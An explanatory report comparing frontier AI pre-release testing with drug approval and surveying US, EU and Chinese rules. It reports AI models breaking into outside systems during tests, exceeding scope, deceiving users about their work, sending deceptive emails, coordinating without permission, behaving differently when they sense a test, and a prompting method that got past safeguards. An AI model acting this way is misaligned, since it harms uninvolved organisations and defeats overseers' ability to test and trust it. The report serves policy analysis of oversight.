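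### Harm that spreads

A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, while a model can help one user injure thousands of others. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and poses little risk, whereas a model that fails its safety tests is still useful to a thief, who may want the very ability that made it fail. A ban on sale does not deal with this danger, so they ask whether regulators should also have to approve large training runs or the operation of large data centres. Salvador's scheme does require permission before training.

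Medicine has some experience with risks that spread. Vaccines and other biological products can transmit infections, but specialists know many of the warning signs. Congress created a form of pre-market approval for vaccines in 1902, 36 years before it required safety evidence for new drugs in general. Approval can therefore cope with risks to third parties when experts understand how those risks spread.

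Open-weight models are harder to fit into this system because nobody can recall them. People who download a model can also run it without the developer's protections. The 100-fold improvement that OpenAI measured depended on such protections, namely instructions and software that the company controls.

A government can demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights, but it cannot impose that rule on a developer in another country, so Carpenter and Ezell think shared international rules matter far more for AI than for medicines. They take some encouragement from Europe, which once had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard, even though the United States might have been expected to weaken its rules to compete. AI regulators may have much less time. In August 2026, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source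 ones, would soon be about as capable as the research model behind its break-in.

### What a regulator can see and stop

The FDA, hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians all see which drug trials are taking place, but AI developers can do most of their testing in private. Carpenter and Ezell found the developers' documentation inconsistent and incomplete, and some details of internal tests may never be written down. For comparison, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send regulators hundreds of measurements every quarter.

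Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish the tests it asks for once their drugs are approved, because they then have less reason to hurry. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

Secret training may be easier to prevent. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador rates it a "shallow" challenge because few data centres have enough computing power to train a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell also see computing power as a promising way to detect hidden development. A few large developers would be easier to supervise than a crowded industry, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that falling costs could let many smaller organisations enter the field.

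Salvador worries more about unauthorised use, another "deep" challenge. A company could show the regulator one model and deploy another, or use a model internally before it is approved. Drug companies have little reason to use their own experimental drugs, but AI companies have a strong reason to use their newest models, which can write software and help with research on the next ones.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies developers' internal use of their own models as a possible source of some of the most severe risks. Apollo, which tests frontier models, is concerned that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might start running itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Either could happen long before the company applied to release anything.

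### When the tests themselves caused harm

In the summer of 2026, three companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI was the first, disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. An internal research model not intended for public release did most of the damage. One team had noticed warning signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July.

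In response to the disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported on July 30 that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

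Meta disclosed a break-in on August 5, which CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted as the third such case in recent weeks. Irregular had provided the environment for that test too. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular's spokesperson attributed the break-in to the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer for running tests.

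The companies explain these events differently. OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" and blames both the models' misaligned behaviour and gaps in its own safeguards. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure, because its models were carrying out an assigned attack in what they had been told was a simulation. The difference matters more for research on AI behaviour than for the design of a first phase of testing, because either kind of failure can give an unapproved model access to a stranger's computers.

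Volunteers in a Phase 1 drug trial agree to the risk, but the organisations that these models broke into did not. AI testing would therefore need a step before its first phase, in which a regulator checks the test environment and decides who may switch off a model's safeguards. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Meta questioned both the company's containment and its process for authorising tests with weaker guardrails. The same checks would have to cover outside testing firms and government laboratories, since one supplier's environments were involved in the incidents at both Anthropic and Meta.

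The regulator would also need a way to stop a test quickly. OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though by then it had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. The company had not run its earlier monitors on those tests. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The FDA can halt a drug trial for the same reason, but a letter from an AI regulator would arrive too late. The regulator would probably have to approve the company's monitoring in advance and let the company's staff stop the test.

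Anthropic points out that internet access makes a test more realistic, so a perfectly sealed environment may reveal less about what a model would do in the real world. A regulator could begin with sealed tests and allow more realistic ones once the environment and monitoring have proved reliable.

The comparison also breaks down on timing. Some of the behaviour behind the OpenAI incident, including unauthorised communication between copies of the model, became more common during training. Apollo argues that tests on a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem. The first phase would have to begin during training and include models that the company never planned to sell.

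Outsiders know about these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If companies had to report incidents during testing, a regulator would get at least some of this information without relying on their goodwill.

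### When a model can recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in 11 million vehicles to reduce emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. *Certified Safe* recounts that regulators learned about the software from an employee who defied supervisors' instructions. Salvador wants stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, and this case is a good argument for it.

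Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests on purpose, but a model could learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, because training may encourage good behaviour specifically in situations that resemble tests. A drug can't recognise that it is being tested. Drug trials do have to allow for the expectations of patients and doctors, often by concealing who received the drug and who received a placebo. Testers have no reliable way to conceal from a model that it is being tested.

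In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical.

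Small average effects do not prove that dangerous models are passing tests. But to a model, a government examiner probably looks more like a laboratory employee than a criminal, and extra caution in front of examiners would make the model seem safer than it is. The problem is also getting harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do.

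In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for part of a test. Early in one run, Claude Mythos 5 correctly wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and went ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs even after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped once it recognised this. Anthropic warns against reading too much into three uncontrolled cases, but the Mythos run shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is in a test.

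Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants testers to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help people anticipate new problems. A regulator could address both concerns by using formal tests to look for dangers and then checking real use for behaviour the tests missed. Carpenter and Ezell also see promise in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which depends less on how the model responds. In 2024 it was still unclear how much these methods could reveal about the largest models.

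### What evaluators can establish

Evaluators can be most confident in their findings when they discover a dangerous capability. A model that breaks into a well-protected test system has shown that it can, but if it fails, the task may have been beyond it, or the testers may have used poor techniques, run out of time or missed that it was deliberately underperforming. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, calls evaluations the best tool available for understanding a model's risks but says there is no perfect way to determine how safe a model is.

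Evaluators' working conditions make a clean result harder to interpret. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes short testing windows, limited access and standard tests that have become too easy for the best models. Some of this would improve if the law guaranteed evaluators enough time and access. Chiodo adds that evaluators need to talk to a company's staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Chiodo also says that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

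Giving evaluators more time with the model would still miss part of the risk. Apollo Research notes that many dangers depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. Evaluators who receive only a finished model cannot tell whether the company monitors all uses of the model or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees, starting well before the model is finished.

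## What testing happens before release today, and can it stop a model?

Outside evaluators already test many frontier models before release, though usually with far less access than Apollo wants. No US federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing, so most American testing depends on voluntary agreements. A few US states, the European Union and China have binding rules, but only China's make a developer wait for a regulator before opening a model to the public.

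### Agreements with government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. It was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until 2025, and it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under that name in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements are memoranda of understanding and are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

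In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its first two agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that examiners can see everything the model can do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

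The invented model Heron needed testing much like CAISI's at its first gate, but CAISI cannot block a release. A developer that declines to sign an agreement breaks no law. If a model does badly, CAISI can tell the company and the rest of the government. NIST describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements". Companies probably do fix much of what the examiners find, since they would rather learn of a flaw from CAISI than after a criminal exploits it. But NIST did not disclose in its announcement whether any of the 40 evaluations delayed a model.

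In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). These included inventing identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5, which selected partners had been using since June, took 17 of the actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In response, it built new network controls and monitoring for its own tests.

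### The June order and the unpublished framework

A month after Hassett compared AI models to FDA drugs, President Trump signed an order that requires far less than drug-style approval. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

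Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. All of this is optional, and a developer that doesn't take part faces no penalty under the order. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If a model is exceptionally good at hacking, it gets a label and perhaps a carefully chosen first group of users, but the order gives nobody the power to forbid its release.

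The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, rather than before public release, so the government could examine it quite early. But 30 days is the maximum, and if the examiners haven't finished by then, nothing in the order stops the model from going to the partners. Even the 1938 drug law let the government postpone a product while it finished reviewing the application.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. Developers also cannot run the benchmark themselves because it is classified, although the agencies may share their assessments with them.

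On May 21, Trump rejected an earlier draft that included a 90-day review, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web describes the review as mandatory, while IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes it as voluntary. If The Next Web is right, the United States would have had mandatory testing if Trump had signed the draft. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that even under the voluntary version, companies could come to feel they have to comply with the review windows and the trusted-partner tier.

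The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 4 the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from reporters' sources. Nolan writes that it reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told her it does not clearly define either condition. A mix of officials, rather than one agency, runs the review.

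The government reportedly wants companies to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. That timing makes sense for checking the finished product and its safeguards, but it would miss problems that appear during training, which is when OpenAI's models began to communicate without permission. However, the framework reportedly keeps a submitted model in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use it. If so, it addresses what Apollo and others consider a major gap, the use of unreleased models inside the company.

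Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, appear to be outside the framework. Some of their developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

Without the framework's text, nobody outside the meetings can tell what officials are supposed to do about a bad result. On September 9, ARI and other groups asked Trump to release it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan also objects to hiding oversight inside the national security agencies and has co-sponsored a bill to put it under civilian control.

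### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to adopt for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
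2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Monitoring during training would address a weakness of tests on finished models, and a board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor would find it harder to claim it didn't know about problems. But under the accord, the auditor judges whether the company's controls work, not whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The accord resembles the FDA's factory inspections, with a private inspector and no decision on the product itself.

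The accord creates no new legal requirements. The only thing a company might lose by refusing to sign is the president's goodwill, and the accord sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks its promises. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, has not signed. If an audit finds a problem, the company should fix it, but it does not need anyone's permission to release the model in the meantime.

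Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts the reactions of David Sacks and Dario Amodei, who had been arguing about AI safety for months. Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed but called the accord only "a start". The text says it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

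### OpenAI's withheld model

The best example of self-policing came on September 28, when OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects and was not reliable enough to release.

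The model was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also did badly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable, rather than fix this one for release. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

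So voluntary testing can stop a release, even when the product is commercially attractive and nearly ready. OpenAI deserves credit for that. The two faults are fairly subtle, and a regulator that tested only for help with weapons and hacking would probably have approved the model.

But OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and decided whether the model met it. It compared the model with its predecessor, which is a sensible way to detect problems but makes the standard depend on how well the predecessor behaved. A company whose previous model was more deceptive than GPT-6.1 Astra could have released Astra as an improvement.

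OpenAI was also under unusual pressure because it was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. A day after the announcement, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. OpenAI therefore heard warnings from its own staff at least twice but acted promptly only once, and no rule determined which warning it would act on.

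A single cancelled release also cannot show how often voluntary testing works, because companies have more reason to announce that they held back a dangerous model than that they released one after worrying test results.

### How export controls took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government used a law unrelated to testing to stop a frontier model. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On June 12 it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person lived. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

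Export controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad, but they also cover sharing sensitive technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department uses these letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but that an order covering every foreigner worldwide was unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

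The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, most of them its own weaker models, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work.

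Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence when it acted. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order, that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every attempt to get round its safeguards. This is a problem for any rule that fails a model over one successful attempt, including the strict rule at Heron's last gate before general release. A workable rule has to consider how much harm a successful method makes possible compared with tools that people already have.

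Before the launch, the US government, Britain's institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. This good result in voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic from an order three days after release, and a bad result would not automatically have prevented the launch.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26, in a second letter, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing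 a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that it blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators. DW reports that Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, tied the withdrawal to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

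An outsider's test result had therefore led the government to shut down a commercial product within days and obtain changes before it returned. No CAISI agreement lets the government do this. Anthropic could not simply ignore the letter, because a wilful breach of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, far more than the maximum sentence for selling an unapproved drug.

But export law is a poor substitute for approval before release. The public had Fable 5 for three days before the government acted, which is long enough for an attacker to misuse it. The order also restricted access by foreigners rather than dangerous uses, so if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving all Americans, including criminals.

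The legal basis may not be secure either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds two new claims of authority in the letter. For the first time, the department treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of cloud software. A bill before Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

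The department did not hold a formal review with other agencies, and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). When the FDA suspends a drug as an imminent hazard, the statute at least guarantees the company a hearing afterwards. Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. Anthropic still supports a government power to block releases, but wants it to rest on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

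Seeing the government take a competitor's models offline probably made it harder for other companies to refuse its voluntary requests. On June 26, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. Mayer Brown quotes the company describing this as a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Executive Order 14409 did not oblige the developer to agree to the limited release.

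### Disclosure laws in the states

Laws that apply to every large developer do not have to rely on a company's nerves or goodwill. The main ones differ greatly in what they require before release and in what a government can do afterwards:

| Law | What a developer must do before release | If it does not comply | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the new model | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | The state cannot block release |
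| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | The state cannot block release |
| EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| China's generative AI rules | Pass a security assessment and register the service | Regulators can order it to suspend the service | The service cannot open to the public |

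California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Salvador uses, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and explain how much it used outside evaluators. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

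A developer could publish terrible test results and lawfully release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbade it. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, for example by releasing a model above a danger level it had promised not to exceed. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

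New York came closer to requiring developers to pass a test before release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature approved in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. The new version gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, less time than California allows, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 also relies mainly on disclosure.

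These laws are still useful because a published framework gives journalists, customers and courts a standard to hold a company to, and incident reports give regulators evidence they would otherwise have to ask companies to share voluntarily. But the state laws are closer to a duty to publish than a duty to be tested, because developers can do all the testing themselves.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

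The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by having people attack it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

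The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the law. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. The code requires models to pass, but each company writes its own criteria, and the regulator may not see the results until the model is about to reach customers.

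The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, ask for access to source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores one of these measures, faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks its other duties.

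This is the only arrangement in force in the West designed to let a government act on a bad test result. Its grounds and procedures are in a public statute, so it also comes much closer to the process Anthropic asked for than the Commerce Department's letter does. But the burden of proof is the reverse of drug law's, because a model stays on sale in Europe unless the Commission finds a good enough reason to remove it. A dangerous model could reach millions of people while the AI Office was still arranging access to it.

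### China's tests before public release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That description fits almost any general-purpose chatbot. The company applies to its provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which passes the application to the national office. This is officially called "filing", but regulators can test the model and send an application back, so in practice it works much like a licence.

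Requirements published by the TC260 standards committee in 2024 set a numerical pass mark, which no Western law does. They list 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and checks the answers to a random sample of 1,000, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. It also samples at least 300 questions from a separate set that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The model also fails if it refuses more than 5% of a third set of questions, which it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

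These pass marks would be far too low for the dangers that worry Western regulators. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden requests still answers one in 20, so somebody who made 60 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Regulators might tolerate a few rude or politically awkward answers, but not one good answer about making a pathogen more infectious. The tests also mainly cover what a chatbot tells the public. They were not designed to check whether a model can break into computer systems, deceive its developer or act without permission, and the rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

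China has shown that a government can run compulsory checks before release without halting its AI industry. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the required national filing.

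## What legal powers would let a test result stop a release?

China's internet regulator can block the public release of a chatbot that fails a test. No American regulator has that power, but by early December 2026 members of Congress, AI companies and advocacy groups had drafted about ten federal bills or frameworks on frontier AI. They differ mainly in what happens after a bad result. Some would punish only a developer that avoids the test, while others would let the government keep a model off the market because of its test result.

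### Bills that punish only a refusal

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy in the online archive AGORA (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a covered system without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day.

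The bill wouldn't let the department refuse a release. It forbids deployment until the developer complies, which resembles drug approval, but a developer complies by taking part in the testing. The department would test the model, report on its risks and recommend ways to contain it. If the report found that the model deceives its operators and could help a terrorist group, a developer that had cooperated fully could still release it the same day. The bill also doesn't require the tests to finish before release.

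The senators may have left out a veto on purpose. The bill's stated aim is to give Congress evidence for later rules, and the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is close to the gradual learning that Carpenter and Ezell favour, though the bill also includes very large fines.

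The bill's threshold would be hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Until then, the bill would not cover dangerous models trained with less computing power than the threshold.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061, U.S. Senate, July 2026) avoids that problem by looking at what a model can do. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at NIST would develop the tests for deciding which models qualify. The drawback is that a developer has to test its model before it knows whether the law applies.

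A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. Companies that operate critical infrastructure could also try the model against their own systems in a secure NSA facility. That would give them a head start much like the one Heron's selected partners had.

The NSA would then share its advice, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill does not require the developer to wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model. The bill also has no procedure for settling disputes over the results. Suppose a company gives the NSA access to its model, Heron, on March 1, and on March 15 the agency discovers that Heron can shut down a regional power grid. The company could read the agency's advice and lawfully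 release Heron unchanged on March 22.

A developer can avoid even the penalty for withholding access. The Attorney General must give it seven days to comply before taking it to court, and it owes no fine if it withdraws the model and gives the NSA access. A company could therefore skip the test, sell the model until the government noticed, continue for up to a week after that, and pay no fine. This would be harder for a company that had published its weights, because it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

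Another of Warner's bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, set the period at 45 days. The extra time would let examiners examine models more thoroughly, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone the power to refuse a release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill with an objection on September 29, 2026.

Compulsory access would still help. In June the government acted against Fable 5 only after the public had it. Under S. 5061, officials would have had at least three weeks before release to produce their own evidence, which they could have used to justify an export-control order. But LawAI, a legal think tank, considers it "a serious problem" for the government to rely on legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible. A law that only required testing would give officials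 better evidence, but they would still have to rely on those powers to stop a release.

### How a mandatory test can fail to bind

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. An executive order the same week had made such testing voluntary. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's June comments on the blueprint, found two gaps in the central requirement. CAISI could not block a release, and if it had not finished its evaluation by the deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway, as a drug company could under the 1938 Act.

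Either gap would weaken the test, and together they make it very weak. Khan concludes that the requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

That capacity has to cover the busiest month as well as the average one. Suppose the law gives CAISI 30 days for each model, and each of its two teams needs all 30 days for one evaluation. The teams can test about 24 models a year, enough for five developers releasing four models each if submissions are spread evenly. But if four developers submit models in the same week, CAISI can finish only two evaluations in time, and the other two models go on sale without a completed test. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a reason to submit in a crowded week.

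If the models had to wait instead, the same staff shortage would delay two launches, and the companies would probably start asking Congress to give CAISI more money. Under the blueprint's default they would have no reason to ask, because an understaffed CAISI would not delay their launches.

Khan also objects that the blueprint does not define "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Such definitions can take years to settle. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government had not decided which incidents they must report.

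OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a single sentence, while the evaluation methods would take years to develop. Khan warns of a period when the state laws are gone and the federal system can't yet function. The blueprint's remaining pressure on developers is that they would stay liable for severe harms. That could matter a great deal, but the blueprint covers liability in one general principle and leaves the rest to Congress.

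### Anthropic's changing proposals

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its own framework alongside an essay by Dario Amodei. On paper, the framework would require companies to pass its tests. Khan describes it as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. Penalties would depend on a company's revenue.

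In October, *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Next Web reported that the government would have to show this to a court.

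Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment might therefore have no duty to report it until the two months were over. An amendment could easily make the 72 hours run from the discovery instead.

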